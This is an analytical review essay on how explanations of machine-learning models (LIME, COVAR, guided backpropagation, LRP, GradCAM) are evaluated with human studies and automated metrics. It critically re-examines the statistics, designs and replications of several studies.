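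Suppose one group agrees with the model on 90% of faces, with the disagreements split evenly between "happy" and "angry". Each kind of agreement then has a probability of 0.45 and each kind of disagreement 0.05, while by chance alone each of the four would have a probability of 0.25. The mutual information is 0.9 × log₂(0.45/0.25) + 0.1 × log₂(0.05/0.25), or 0.531 bits. At 5 seconds per face, the ITR is 0.106 bits per second. A second group agrees with the model on 80% of faces and takes 8 seconds per face. Its mutual information is 0.278 bits and its ITR is 0.035 bits per second, about a third of the first group's.

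Schmidt and Biessmann measure the ITR with and without explanations and use the increase as a measure of the explanation method's quality. To check whether people follow the model too closely, they also define a trust coefficient, which is the ITR against the model's predictions divided by the ITR against the true labels. If the first group matches the truth on 85% of faces, their answers carry 0.390 bits of information about the truth, and the coefficient is 0.531/0.390, or about 1.36. A value above 1 means that people's answers carry more information about the model's predictions than about the truth.

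Mutual information can be high even when people consistently disagree with the model, because it measures how well their answers predict the model's. Someone who gives the opposite of the model's answer on 90% of faces gets 0.531 bits, the same as someone who agrees on 90%. With nine classes, a group that always swapped the names of two categories would get the same score as if it had used them correctly. Reporting the rate of agreement next to the ITR would expose such cases.

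### Two experiments on text

Schmidt and Biessmann tested their measure on Amazon Mechanical Turk. In one experiment, workers read descriptions of books and chose one of nine categories. In the other, they read 1,024 film reviews from IMDb and marked each as positive or negative. Nine workers labelled each text. For each label, the software chose at random whether to show the text plain, with three words highlighted by LIME, or with three highlighted by a simpler method called COVAR. COVAR selects words whose presence tends to go together with the model's prediction across the whole test set. The text appeared only after the worker clicked a start button, so that the timing was accurate.

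The workers had to give the correct label. They never saw the model's predictions and did not know there was a model. The model was a simple classifier based on word counts, with an accuracy of about 87%.

| Task and highlights | Accuracy | Seconds per text | ITR against model | ITR against truth | Trust coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Books, none | 61.67% | 8.67 | 0.156 | 0.165 | 0.946 |
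| Books, LIME | 64.50% | 8.10 | 0.179 | 0.187 | 0.956 |
| Books, COVAR | 65.87% | 8.12 | 0.189 | 0.197 | 0.959 |
| IMDb, none | 78.01% | 8.91 | 0.020 | 0.028 | 0.713 |
| IMDb, LIME | 81.72% | 7.18 | 0.045 | 0.047 | 0.961 |
| IMDb, COVAR | 84.52% | 6.66 | 0.072 | 0.060 | 1.215 |

Both methods made workers faster and more accurate on average. COVAR had the higher ITR on both tasks, although it took only about a fiftieth of LIME's computing time. In a separate check on the books, highlighting random words lowered the ITR by 4.5%, so the benefit did not come merely from highlighting some words.

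Schmidt and Biessmann conclude that explanations can more than double productivity, based on an increase from 0.028 to 0.060 bits per second on IMDb. The size of the gain depends heavily on the unit. Workers produced about 5.3 correct labels a minute without highlights and about 7.6 with COVAR, a 45% increase, which would matter more to an employer who pays for correct labels. The gain is larger in bits because accuracy rose by 6.5 percentage points, and mutual information rises steeply with accuracy in this range.

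The ITR is also a poor way to compare tasks, which is one of its proposed uses. The rates for books are several times those for film reviews, even though the workers made far more mistakes with the books. This is because a choice among nine book categories carries more information than a choice between two for film reviews.

A more basic problem is that the trust coefficient would be the same if everyone had taken twice as long, although Schmidt and Biessmann write that it reflects the time people spend on their decisions as well as their agreement with the model. The coefficient is a ratio of two rates computed from the same answers, so both are divided by the same average time, which cancels. The published figures match this calculation. On IMDb without highlights, workers correctly labelled 87.2% of positive reviews and about 69% of negative ones, which comes to 0.252 bits per review.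 Dividing by the average time of 8.91 seconds gives the published rate of 0.028 bits per second. Each published coefficient is the ratio of the two published rates, apart from rounding.

The coefficient also depends on the model's accuracy, so a value of 1.2 means different things for different models. With two balanced classes and a model that is right 87% of the time, a worker who copied its prediction on every review would get about 2.26, and a worker who made no mistakes would get 0.44. If the model were right 99% of the time, the same two workers would get 1.09 and 0.92.

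Schmidt and Biessmann interpret the 1.215 for COVAR on IMDb as a sign that workers trusted the model too much. The workers did not know the model existed, so "trust" is the wrong word, though the highlights may well have steered them towards its mistakes. These workers were also the most accurate in the experiment. Establishing over-reliance would require looking separately at the reviews that the model got wrong, rather than averaging over all reviews.

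### Predicting the model with and without explanations

Hase and Bansal designed their simulation tests to isolate the effect of the explanation. They used two datasets, one of sentences from film reviews and one of census records, from which a model predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. They tested LIME and four other methods. Anchor finds a rule, such as the presence of a certain word, under which the prediction rarely changes. A prototype method shows the most similar example that the model has learned, and a decision-boundary method shows a series of edits that reverses the prediction. The fourth method combines LIME with these three.

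In the forward test, participants studied 16 examples with the model's predictions and then predicted its output on 16 or 32 new inputs. They next studied the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted the model's output on the same new inputs again. They could not look at any explanations while predicting, because many explanations reveal the model's output. LIME's, for example, includes the model's predicted probability. Earlier experiments had often explained the same input whose output participants had to predict. A later measure, the Utility score, also withholds explanations during prediction. One drawback is that some participants said they had trouble remembering what they had learned. In the counterfactual test, participants could see the explanation for the original input while predicting the model's output for an edited version.

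Before seeing explanations, participants predicted 63% of outputs correctly for film reviews and 71% for census records. LIME raised accuracy on the census records by 11.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval ±8.8), and the prototype method raised accuracy in the counterfactual tests by 9.5 points (±8.6). None of the other effects, including the combined method's gain of 0.3 points on the census records, was statistically significant.

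These results are weaker evidence than they may seem, both for and against the explanations. Hase and Bansal made twenty such comparisons, some of them on overlapping data, and about one in twenty would be significant by chance even if no explanation had any effect. The intervals are also so wide that a real benefit could easily have gone unnoticed, and Hase and Bansal advise caution for this reason. For the combined method on film reviews, the interval runs from a loss of about 7 points to a gain of about 15.

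Hase and Bansal's comparison of ratings with performance has become a common argument against asking people for their opinions. Participants gave LIME and the combined method the highest ratings on both kinds of data, but they were not detectably better at predicting the model's output on the edited input when they rated an explanation more highly. For film reviews, a rating of 5 instead of 4 went with a change in accuracy of somewhere between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points, and for census records the range was −2.6 to +5.3. These results show that a connection between ratings and performance can't be assumed, but Hase and Bansal note that they don't prove there is none. The data are compatible with a gain of 5 points per rating step, which would make ratings quite useful.

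Practice is harder to rule out. Hase and Bansal attribute any improvement between the two rounds to the explanations alone, since nothing else about the materials changed. However, the participants had also studied the examples a second time and were answering the same questions again. The study had no group that repeated the test without explanations, which would have shown how much people improve without them. Schmidt and Biessmann avoided this problem by assigning highlights at random. In their design, however, a worker who learned from highlighted reviews which words to look for could use that knowledge on plain ones, which would shrink the difference between the conditions.

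### Pay and sample size

Crowd workers are not expensive. Zafar and colleagues paid workers on the crowdsourcing site Toloka $6 to label 50 film reviews and $10 to label 50 Wikipedia articles, aiming for $11 an hour. They collected 2,150 labels for the reviews and 1,950 for the articles, so paying the workers would have cost about $650. Hase and Bansal paid $15 an hour and tested their 32 participants in person. They needed students who had taken a course in computer science or statistics, because several of the explanations involve probabilities.

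The number of answers can be a misleading measure of the evidence. Zafar and colleagues collected 2,150 labels for film reviews, but these came from only 43 completed sets of 50. One careful or careless worker affects 50 labels at once, yet their chi-square test treats every label as independent, which tends to make differences look more certain than they are. Schmidt and Biessmann used the same kind of test. Hase and Bansal accounted for the grouping by resampling whole participants and questions, which is one reason their intervals are wide.

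By a rough calculation, an experimenter needs about 900 independent answers in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 80% to 85% accuracy. If each person gives 50 answers, even a correlation of 0.05 between two answers from the same person raises the requirement to about 3,100 answers, or 63 people. Paying each person $6 brings the total to $378 per explanation method. That is affordable for three methods, but testing a thousand variants of one attribution method would cost $378,000, whereas an automated metric would need some computing time.

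Zafar and colleagues calculated their sample size in advance, using effects estimated in a pilot study. This meets the standard in *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research* (2023), a review of user studies from 2012 to 2022, which counts a sample as justified if the researchers made any effort beforehand to ensure that it was adequate. Suh and colleagues found that many papers do not report participants' expertise or whether they had any relationship to the researchers.

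### Inattention and chatbots

Online participants may also not read the explanations they are shown. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), an experiment on decision support, many participants spent little time on the explanation. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) names low motivation and a long completion time as risks to its own results. Screening helps remove people who are careless about the whole task. Hase and Bansal dropped two participants who failed a comprehension test and one who finished implausibly fast. But an experimenter who also removes people who work conscientiously and skip only the heatmap will overestimate how much it helps in practice, because busy professionals may skip it too.

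Since the arrival of ChatGPT, experimenters also have to ask whether a person gave the answer. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence on how often participants use AI, in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*. They matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 people who used it at least weekly with the same people's records on Prolific, a recruitment platform for research. Although 68% had used ChatGPT for a study at least once, it had contributed to only 1% of their 712,930 submissions. Five per cent of the workers accounted for 64% of the affected submissions. The true figure could be higher, because most of these people also used other AI services that the researchers could not observe. It could also be lower for Prolific as a whole, because the sample contained only regular ChatGPT users.

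Workers on other platforms may use language models much more. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, gave the same short survey to about 50 people on Prolific and 49 on Mechanical Turk in the summer of 2025. They suspected fewer than 10% on Prolific of using a language model, but more than 80% on Mechanical Turk. Their samples were small, and they inferred the use of a model from signs such as copying and pasting but couldn't confirm it. Still, the gap is large, and Schmidt and Biessmann ran their experiments on Mechanical Turk several years before ChatGPT. Anyone who repeats those experiments there today can't assume that the workers are comparable to the original ones.

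Researchers notice workers' use of language models mainly in written answers. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) surveyed 100 researchers who had collected free text through crowdsourcing, and 44 said they had seen answers from a language model, which they most often recognised by style. Experiments on explanations usually ask for a choice or a rating, where style can't reveal a model's use. Sehgal and colleagues found that about half of the affected submissions involved answers of this kind, and Prolific's detector checks only open-ended questions. Workers also had little to lose. In all 60 cases where the instructions had clearly forbidden AI and the researchers had decided whether to pay, they paid.

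A chatbot can classify a film review without any highlights, so its answers would be much the same in every condition and would dilute any real difference between conditions. Sehgal and colleagues cite a simulation in which AI help in 10% of submissions reduced an effect from 0.40 standard deviations to 0.36. The reduction would usually be small at the 1% they observed. Tasks that last a few seconds should be affected even less, because participants hardly have time to consult a chatbot, and Sehgal and colleagues did find AI help more often in longer studies.

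### Do the findings repeat?

Zafar and colleagues, including Schmidt and Biessmann, tested IMDb reviews again two years after the first experiments and got the opposite result. Workers labelled 87% of plain reviews correctly, but 80% when the software highlighted individual words and 84% when it highlighted sentences. The ITR, measured against the true labels, fell from 0.009 to 0.005 bits per second with highlighted words and stayed at 0.009 with highlighted sentences.

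Almost everything except the source of the reviews had changed since the earlier experiment, so this was not a strict replication. The model was BERT, a neural network much more complex than a word-count classifier, the explanations came from SHAP instead of LIME or COVAR, and the software highlighted a tenth of each text instead of three words. The workers also took about 40 seconds per review, compared with 9 before, and were considerably more accurate without help than the earlier workers had been. Zafar and colleagues suspect that highlights are useful only when the task is hard. In their second experiment, workers judged whether Wikipedia articles were promotional, and accuracy was 62% without highlights and 65% with highlighted sentences. That difference is consistent with their suspicion, and they describe it as a substantial improvement, but it was not statistically significant.

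Whatever the cause, the earlier finding that highlighted words help people classify film reviews does not hold in general. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) suggests that many of the inconsistencies between user studies come from differences in participants' expertise, for instance between crowd workers and data scientists, and recommends repeating studies with other groups.

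Repeating an experiment requires the original materials. Collins, in *Why I don't trust most human-AI interaction experimental research*, estimates that fewer than 10% of the papers he has read on human-AI interaction make their data openly available, and says their descriptions of the software are often too thin to rebuild it from. This is one reader's experience, reported in a blog post that was not only about explanations.

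Human judgements can be repeatable when the materials are available. Loakman and Lin (2024), in *ReproHum #0087-01*, followed the original instructions for an experiment in which people ranked three explanations of a fact-checking verdict by how well they covered the important points. With 40 claims and new participants, they found slightly different numbers but a similar pattern, which supported the original conclusions. But the participants only gave their opinions of the explanations and did not have to use them for anything.

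## What did the direct comparison of the two kinds of metric find?

Biessmann and Refiano showed people and a neural network the same photographs of faces, leaving visible only the pixels that one of three attribution methods had ranked highest. They scored each method by how well people recognised the expression and by how well the network did. People did best with guided backpropagation, less well with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) and worst with the plain gradient. No method was clearly best for the network.

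Biessmann and Refiano concluded in their 2019 preprint that automated metrics are not representative of what makes an explanation useful to people. They repeated this in the shorter workshop paper of 2021, whose title makes the stronger claim that the two kinds of metric "Are Not Correlated". The experiment shows that the two kinds of ranking can differ, but it is too small, and its automated score too weak, to show that they are unrelated.

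### Ten faces and ten masks

The photographs came from the extended Cohn-Kanade collection, which covers seven expressions, but Biessmann and Refiano used only the 45 angry and 69 happy faces. They avoided collections such as ImageNet because a heatmap there can look good just by marking the object's location, whereas an expression is a complex pattern within a face. The classifier was EmoPy, an open-source network for recognising emotions, and the iNNvestigate software package computed the heatmaps.

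For each heatmap they made ten masks, which showed only the top-ranked 5, 6, 8, 11, 15, 19, 26, 34, 45 and 60% of the pixels. Participants saw these fragments of the photograph without a coloured heatmap or the network's answer, and for each one clicked "anger", "happiness" or "I don't know".

The spacing of the masks follows the Weber-Fechner law, a classic result of psychophysics. Weber's part of it is that the smallest difference people notice is roughly a fixed fraction of what is already there. If someone holding 100 grams can just notice 2 grams more, the same person holding 200 grams will need 4. Fechner inferred that the perceived strength *p* of a stimulus grows with the logarithm of its physical strength *S*:

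*p* = *k* × ln(*S* / *S*₀)

Here *S*₀ is the weakest stimulus a person can detect and *k* is a constant. If the law holds for visible pixels, going from 5% to 10% should seem as large a step as going from 30% to 60%, because both double the number of visible pixels. To go from 5% to 60% in nine steps that seem equal, each mask must therefore show 12^(1/9), or about 1.32, times as many pixels as the one before.

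The logarithmic spacing puts six of the ten masks below 20%, whereas equal differences would have put only three there. Biessmann and Refiano did not test whether the law applies to the share of pixels in view, but the spacing was still a good choice because the three methods turned out to differ most near 15%.

The participants were 62 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each saw ten faces, five happy and five angry, under all three methods. This gave each person 30 sequences of ten masks, or 300 judgements, for a total of 18,600. The sequences appeared in random order, but each ran from the fewest pixels to the most. A session was meant to last about ten minutes, or two seconds per judgement. At the advertised $11 an hour, the whole experiment would have cost only about $114 in pay.

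For the automated score, Biessmann and Refiano fed the masked photographs to EmoPy and recorded its accuracy. This version of the perturbation test reveals the top-ranked pixels instead of hiding them. They also ranked the three methods separately for each face and mask size. The human rankings used the share of the 62 participants who answered correctly. The network gives only one answer per image, so its rankings used cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the correct emotion. If the correct emotion is "happy" and the network gives it a probability of 0.8 under one mask and 0.6 under another, the losses are 0.22 and 0.51, and the first mask ranks higher even though the network's answer is the same.

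### How people and the network performed

People's accuracy was as low as 20% with the smallest masks and rose steadily as more pixels became visible. With 60% of the pixels visible, everyone named the right emotion. Until about 45% were visible, people were most accurate with guided backpropagation and least accurate with the gradient. Above that level, they recognised the expression reliably with any method.

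The network behaved less regularly. Its accuracy peaked with around 30% of the pixels visible, where it was higher than on intact photographs, and fell unevenly as the masks hid more. At some mask sizes the network did best with the gradient, which was people's worst method. Biessmann and Refiano noticed some advantage for guided backpropagation at 19% and 26%. They write that people's results do not reflect this trend. This is puzzling, because people also did best with guided backpropagation at most mask sizes, including 19%. The workshop paper omits the observation.

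Someone guessing between two emotions would be right half the time, so people's score of 20% with small masks suggests that "I don't know" counted as an error. With 6% of the pixels visible, participants named an emotion in 663 of 1,860 judgements and chose "I don't know" in the other 1,197. With 6% to 15% visible, they named an emotion almost twice as often with guided backpropagation as with the gradient.

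Accuracy in this experiment therefore depends on both how often people answered and how often their answers were right. If people were right in 80% of the answers they gave with either method, but answered 30% of the time with the gradient and 60% of the time with guided backpropagation, their accuracy would be 24% and 48%. The whole difference would come from willingness to answer. That willingness may well be justified, since people usually answer when they can make something out. But neither version of the study reports accuracy for only the answers people gave. A forced choice between the two emotions would have kept willingness to answer from affecting accuracy.

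The same scoring undermines one of the comparisons between people and machines. Biessmann and Refiano report that people did worse than the network with 6% of the pixels visible and better with more than 45%, which they interpret as a difference between human and machine cognition. But the network had no "I don't know" option, so it could score about 50% on a balanced set of faces even with no pixels visible.

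Response times were less informative than accuracy. They were short with the smallest masks, when most people could see that they had no chance of recognising the expression. They rose slightly near 15%, then fell again as people recognised the expression and kept clicking the same button. Once someone has settled on an answer, the response time mostly measures how long they take to click. Biessmann and Refiano do not rank the methods by these times, and the workshop paper gives no response-time results.

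Repetition also complicates the comparison, because participants saw each face three times, once under each method. By the end of the first sequence they had seen 60% of the face and knew the answer, so in 20 of the 30 sequences an attentive participant could rely on memory. The random order should have spread this advantage evenly over the methods, but recognising a familiar face from fragments is a different task from reading an unknown expression, and a mask that preserves outlines may especially help with recognition. Analysing only the first sequence for each face would avoid the problem but discard two-thirds of the data.

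### When the network was wrong

The preprint also includes an analysis that the workshop paper omits. For the cases the network got wrong, Biessmann and Refiano counted how often people gave the same wrong answer. When 6% to 19% of the pixels were visible, people tended to repeat the network's errors more often with guided backpropagation than with the other methods. They conclude that more intuitive explanations make people more accurate but also make them replicate the model's mistakes.

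If so, the method that people did best with also encouraged over-reliance. But the participants never saw the network's answer, so they could follow it only if the visible pixels led them to it. With two emotions to choose from, agreeing with a wrong network means naming the wrong emotion, and people who answer more often will make more such errors.

For example, suppose the network classifies a happy face as angry. With the gradient, 60% of participants choose "I don't know", 30% say "happy" and 10% say "angry". With guided backpropagation, 20% choose "I don't know", 60% say "happy" and 20% say "angry". Agreement with the network's mistake doubles, although three-quarters of the participants who name an emotion are right in both cases. One could separate steering from willingness to answer by comparing the rates of wrong answers on faces that the network classified correctly. If guided backpropagation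 raised the rate as much on those faces, the network's mistakes would not explain the increase. The preprint does not report these rates.

### Why the result does not show that the metrics are unrelated

Neither version of the study reports a correlation coefficient. The claim in the title is based on a comparison of average ranks, which separated the three methods in people's results but not in the network's.

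Three methods can be ranked in only six ways, so an automated metric that ranked them at random would match people's ranking one time in six. Even perfect agreement would therefore have been weak evidence of a relationship, and a failure to agree is weak evidence against one. Four methods can be ranked in 24 ways, so a perfect match by chance would be fairly surprising. Biessmann and Refiano say they used only three methods for simplicity and mainly wanted to illustrate the approach.

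Biessmann and Refiano could have computed a correlation coefficient from all 300 pairs of human and network scores (ten faces, ten masks and three methods). A coefficient that pooled all mask sizes might well be positive, because they note that both people and the network generally did worse with smaller masks. The claim that the metrics are uncorrelated can make sense only for comparisons at the same mask size.

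A more serious difficulty is that EmoPy could hardly tell the two emotions apart. The preprint reports that it correctly labelled 47% of the angry faces and 67% of the happy ones (its recall for each emotion). Combined with the number of faces, these figures imply the following counts.

| True expression | Network says "angry" | Network says "happy" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angry | 21 | 24 | 45 |
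| Happy | 23 | 46 | 69 |
| Total | 44 | 70 | 114 |

The network was right on 67 of 114 faces, or 58.8%. Always answering "happy" would have been right on 69, or 60.5%. A chi-square test on these counts gives a *p*-value of about 0.15, so if the network's answers had nothing to do with the expressions, a table at least this uneven would still turn up roughly one time in seven.

Biessmann and Refiano call this performance imperfect but competitive for the task, and they point out that all three methods explained the same network, so none had a better network to work with. But the automated score needs a network whose accuracy can fall. On a set with equal numbers of happy and angry faces, this network's accuracy would be about 57%, while guessing would give 50%, so a perfect mask and a useless one might differ by 7 percentage points. If the network saw the same ten faces as the participants,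 a single face would change its accuracy by 10 percentage points.

The results also depend heavily on what counts as a correct answer. In the standard perturbation test of Samek and colleagues, the experimenter tracks the score of the class that the network originally predicted, whether or not that prediction was correct. Biessmann and Refiano write only of "predictive performance", but their results indicate that they used the true labels. With most of the pixels visible, the network scored around 60%, which is close to its accuracy on intact photographs. If they had compared its answers with its original predictions, the score should have been much closer to 100%.

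Scoring against the truth penalises faithful masks whenever the network is wrong. If EmoPy classifies a happy face as angry because of a crease between the eyebrows, a faithful mask shows the crease, the network outputs "angry" again, and the mask loses a point. A mask that hid the crease might lead the network to the right answer and so gain a point. Such cases are common, since EmoPy misclassified 47 of the 114 faces. Hiding misleading features may also be why the network did better with 30% of the pixels than with all of them. This score measures how well a mask helps a poor classifier to be right, not how faithful the mask is or how useful it is to a person.

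The two rankings also use very different amounts of data. For each face, people's score averages 62 answers, while the network's comes from one prediction. If the network's ranks were random, a method's average rank over ten faces would fall between about 1.5 and 2.5 in 95% of cases, so only large differences could be distinguished from chance at a given mask size. Pooling the mask sizes adds less information than it seems to, because each mask contains the pixels of the smaller ones. People's ranking is more stable, but it too comes from only ten photographs, and 62 answers about the same ten faces can't show how the methods would rank on other faces.

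In psychological test theory, the correlation between two measures can't be expected to exceed the square root of the product of their reliabilities. If people's ranking had a reliability of 0.9 and the network's had 0.2, the highest correlation to expect would be √0.18, or about 0.42, even if both measured the same underlying quality. These reliabilities are invented, but they illustrate the pattern in the study. A noisy automated score would produce no clear winner whether or not it measured what people care about.

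### What happens to guided backpropagation when the network is scrambled

The method that ranked first in the experiments with people has done poorly on a test designed to catch heatmaps that don't depend on the network. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) start from the idea that a heatmap meant to explain a network should change when the network changes. They replace the network's weights with random numbers, starting with the layer nearest the output and working down until no learned weights are left. At each stage they compute a new heatmap and measure its similarity to the original.

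In a second version, they train a network on images with shuffled labels, which it can only memorise, and compare its heatmaps with those of a network trained on the correct labels. They argue that if an explanation of a CT scan stays the same when the network has learned from randomly assigned diagnoses, it can't have explained the link between scan and diagnosis.

Plain gradients passed both tests. Guided backpropagation failed, and its heatmaps were among the most similar to an edge detector's output. The check is still used. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), for example, applies it to a newer type of image network.

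Part of the original result came from a programming error. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, confirmed a bug in the code of Adebayo and colleagues that had kept the heatmaps of guided backpropagation identical even when the early layers were random. In the corrected version, the heatmaps change once the randomisation reaches those layers. They still don't change when only the last layer is random, which is a problem because that layer turns what the network has detected into a decision.

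The reason is how guided backpropagation treats negative values. In *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) prove that in a simple network with random weights and enough filters, guided backpropagation approximately redraws the input image, whichever class it is meant to explain. The plain gradient gives random noise in the same network.

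A small invented network shows how this happens. Its input is two pixels with brightness 2 and 0. Each hidden unit multiplies the pixels by a pair of weights, adds the results and outputs the sum if it is positive. The pairs are (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). Two units share each pair, one adding to the score for "happy" and the other subtracting from it. With this input, only the four units with pairs (1, 1) and (1, −1) are active. The gradient adds the weights of the two active units that raise the score and subtracts the weights of the two that lower it, which gives (0, 0). Guided backpropagation drops the two that lower the score and adds the weights of the others, which gives (1, 1) + (1, −1) = (2, 0), the same as the input. Swapping all the signs in the output layer turns the score for "happy" into a score for "angry", but guided backpropagation then keeps the two units it dropped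 before and gives (2, 0) again.

In a trained network the copy is only partial. The first layer typically responds to edges, so patches without edges drop out, and later layers remove more of the background, leaving a clean outline of the object. Nie and colleagues computed heatmaps for two randomly chosen classes on each of 10,000 ImageNet images and found that guided backpropagation changed far less between classes than the gradient did. They also altered a photograph of a panda imperceptibly so that the network classified it as a busby, a tall fur hat. The gradient map changed considerably, while the guided backpropagation map stayed almost the same.

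LRP may have a related weakness in several common variants that pass back only positive relevance, though not in the simple rule from the opening section's two-pixel example. Sixt and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, a long chain of such positive-only steps leads to nearly the same pattern wherever the relevance starts. Suppose each of two units passes 60% of its relevance to the unit directly below it and 40% to that unit's neighbour. Relevance that starts entirely on the left is split 60 to 40 after one layer, 52 to 48 after two and 50.4 to 49.6 after three. Relevance that starts entirely on the right is split 49.6 to 50.4 after three layers, so by then it hardly matters which class the explanation started from. In their experiments, a variant of this kind produced almost the same heatmap for "Persian cat" as for "King Charles spaniel" on a picture containing both.

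Some mixed versions of LRP treat the final layers differently and do respond to scrambling. However, Sixt and colleagues found that on one network, scrambling mainly brightened or darkened whole regions. Biessmann and Refiano used a preset from the software package and do not list its rules, so it is unclear how far the criticism applies to their heatmaps.

### Is the randomisation check fair?

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that a method may fail the check because of the images used. If a picture contains a single centred object, a correct heatmap of the trained network will mark that object, and a heatmap of a random network may mark it too, because there is nothing else to mark. Their similarity is then weak evidence about the method.

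They built tasks in which the right heatmap had to look different. In one, each image held a handwritten digit and sometimes a rectangle or circle, and they trained one network to name the digit and another to name the added shape. In another, they placed two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one determined the label. In the examples they show, guided backpropagation marked the relevant object just as well as the gradient did, and its maps for a trained network differed visibly from its maps for an untrained one.

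So guided backpropagation does depend on what a network has learned, at least when training changes which objects the network responds to. This fits the result of the corrected check, in which scrambling the early layers altered the maps. But Yona and Greenfeld compared networks trained for different tasks and did not test whether the map changes with the class it is supposed to explain. Nie and colleagues found guided backpropagation deficient in this respect.

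Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025), in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, interpret the same behaviour more favourably. They extend the proof of Nie and colleagues to LRP and two other methods, and propose that such heatmaps show which information from the input the network has used, rather than how important each pixel is. To support this, they fed guided backpropagation maps back into an image classifier as if they were photographs. When the map alone led to much the same decision as the original image, the classifier was more likely to have classified that image correctly. On this view, an outline of a bird without its branches usefully shows that the network has discarded the branches, but it still does not show why the network chose one species over another.

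Each of Biessmann and Refiano's photographs shows a single face, which is the kind of image Yona and Greenfeld warn about. Any method that traces outlines will mark the eyes, brows and mouth, whether or not the network relies on them. Neither version of the study applies the randomisation check to EmoPy. The workshop paper cites Adebayo and colleagues only as an example of evaluation without people, and does not mention that guided backpropagation failed the check.

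### What people's preference for guided backpropagation means

Participants had to recognise an expression from a small share of the pixels. This is easier when the pixels trace the outline of a mouth, as in a line drawing, than when the same number are scattered over the face, as they tend to be in a noisy gradient map. That difference would explain the ranking without reference to what the network had learned. It would also explain why the advantage vanished once there were enough pixels to show the face under any method.

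Nobody has tested this explanation on these faces, though it would be easy. One could show participants the pixels chosen by an edge detector, and those chosen by guided backpropagation from a copy of EmoPy with random weights. If people did just as well with either, their success would not depend on the network's training. A mask of random pixels would also be a useful control. Schmidt and Biessmann included a similar control with random words in their experiment on book descriptions, but the study of faces has none, so its results can rank the three methods but can't show that any of them helped.

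Biessmann and Refiano could reply that the aim of assisted annotation is a correct label, so a mask that helps people reach it sooner and more often is useful even if it doesn't describe the network faithfully. Guided backpropagation would then deserve its first place. This is a good reply when the explanation saves people effort, as highlighted words do for someone who has to read a long text.

It is less convincing for faces. An annotator who has the whole photograph does not need a mask, and participants made no mistakes once they could see 60% of it. The masks made the task harder only so that something could be measured, so the measurement needs another justification. Biessmann and Refiano argue that a good explanation lets people "intuitively understand a ML prediction". But the participants named the emotion in the photograph, which they could do with perfect accuracy without knowing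 what EmoPy would predict.

A simulation task would have tested that understanding directly, and EmoPy was unusually well suited to one because it was wrong on about two faces in five. A participant who simply named the true emotion would have predicted its answer only 59% of the time, so an explanation that conveyed how the network worked could have improved predictions substantially.

The most valuable part of the study is its design. Most researchers score explanations either with people or by computation, on different images and under different conditions, so disagreements between the results have many possible causes. Biessmann and Refiano used the same masks for both kinds of score and varied the number of visible pixels over a range in which people's performance changes. Anyone could repeat the experiment with an accurate classifier, a dozen attribution methods, a few hundred faces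 that each participant sees only once, and a network score that follows the class originally predicted.

The result is also a counterexample to the assumption that any reasonable-looking automated test will reproduce a human ranking. For one network, one task and one automated score, people's answers separated three explanation methods whose automated scores did not reliably differ. A developer relying on that score would have had no reason to prefer the method that served these participants best. This single case does not show how often automated tests and people disagree, or whether a better automated test would have matched the human ranking.

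## Do other studies find the same gap between metrics and people?

Since Biessmann and Refiano's preprint, several research groups have compared automated scores with human results, using more participants, better classifiers and other kinds of explanation. Most found a weak relationship or none, and in some cases people performed worse with explanations that scored better. In one experiment, however, people did worse when the researchers made the explanations less accurate. Noisy data on similar explanations would also produce weak correlations, so a low coefficient may be due more to the study than to the metric.

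### Localisation scores and decisions about the model's answers

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation*, asked 320 lay users and 11 machine-learning experts to check an image classifier's answers. Participants saw a photograph, the classifier's label and its confidence score, and decided whether the label was right. Some lay users saw nothing else, while the others also saw one of four aids. Two were heatmaps computed from the classifier, one by GradCAM and the other by Extremal Perturbation, which searches for the small set of pixels that gives the label its highest score. The third was a heatmap from a separate program that marks the most prominent object in a picture and ignores the classifier. The fourth showed three training photographs with the predicted label, chosen because the classifier's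 internal features for them were closest to those for the new image.

The researchers used 450 photographs from ImageNet and 450 from Stanford Dogs, which covers 120 breeds. The classifier was right on a third of them and wrong on another third. The rest were adversarial images, which the researchers had altered almost imperceptibly so that the classifier got them wrong. The lay users' average accuracy was as follows.

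| What people saw besides the label | ImageNet | Stanford Dogs |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence score only | 72.44% | 61.71% |
| Confidence and GradCAM | 72.58% | 60.56% |
| Confidence and Extremal Perturbation | 73.85% | 56.67% |
| Confidence and object heatmap | 72.06% | 61.67% |
| Confidence and nearest examples | 76.08% | 57.20% |

On ImageNet, people did best with the nearest examples. The three heatmaps did not differ significantly, so one that contained no information about the classifier helped about as much as GradCAM. On dog images, people who saw nearest examples or Extremal Perturbation heatmaps did significantly worse than people who saw only the confidence score. Few lay users can tell similar breeds apart, and an example of a nearly identical breed can make a wrong label look right.

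These averages come from a set in which two-thirds of the labels were wrong. Nguyen and colleagues also estimated accuracy on ordinary photographs, weighting each type of image by how often it occurs. With this weighting, all three heatmaps raised accuracy on ImageNet by 6 to 8 percentage points over the classifier alone, compared with 4 points for confidence scores. On dogs, nearest examples now ranked first, at 82.88%, slightly above the classifier's 81.14%. In the small expert group, six people with nearest examples averaged 76.67% and five with GradCAM averaged 68.00%. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024), a review, also found that other types of explanation usually outperformed heatmaps.

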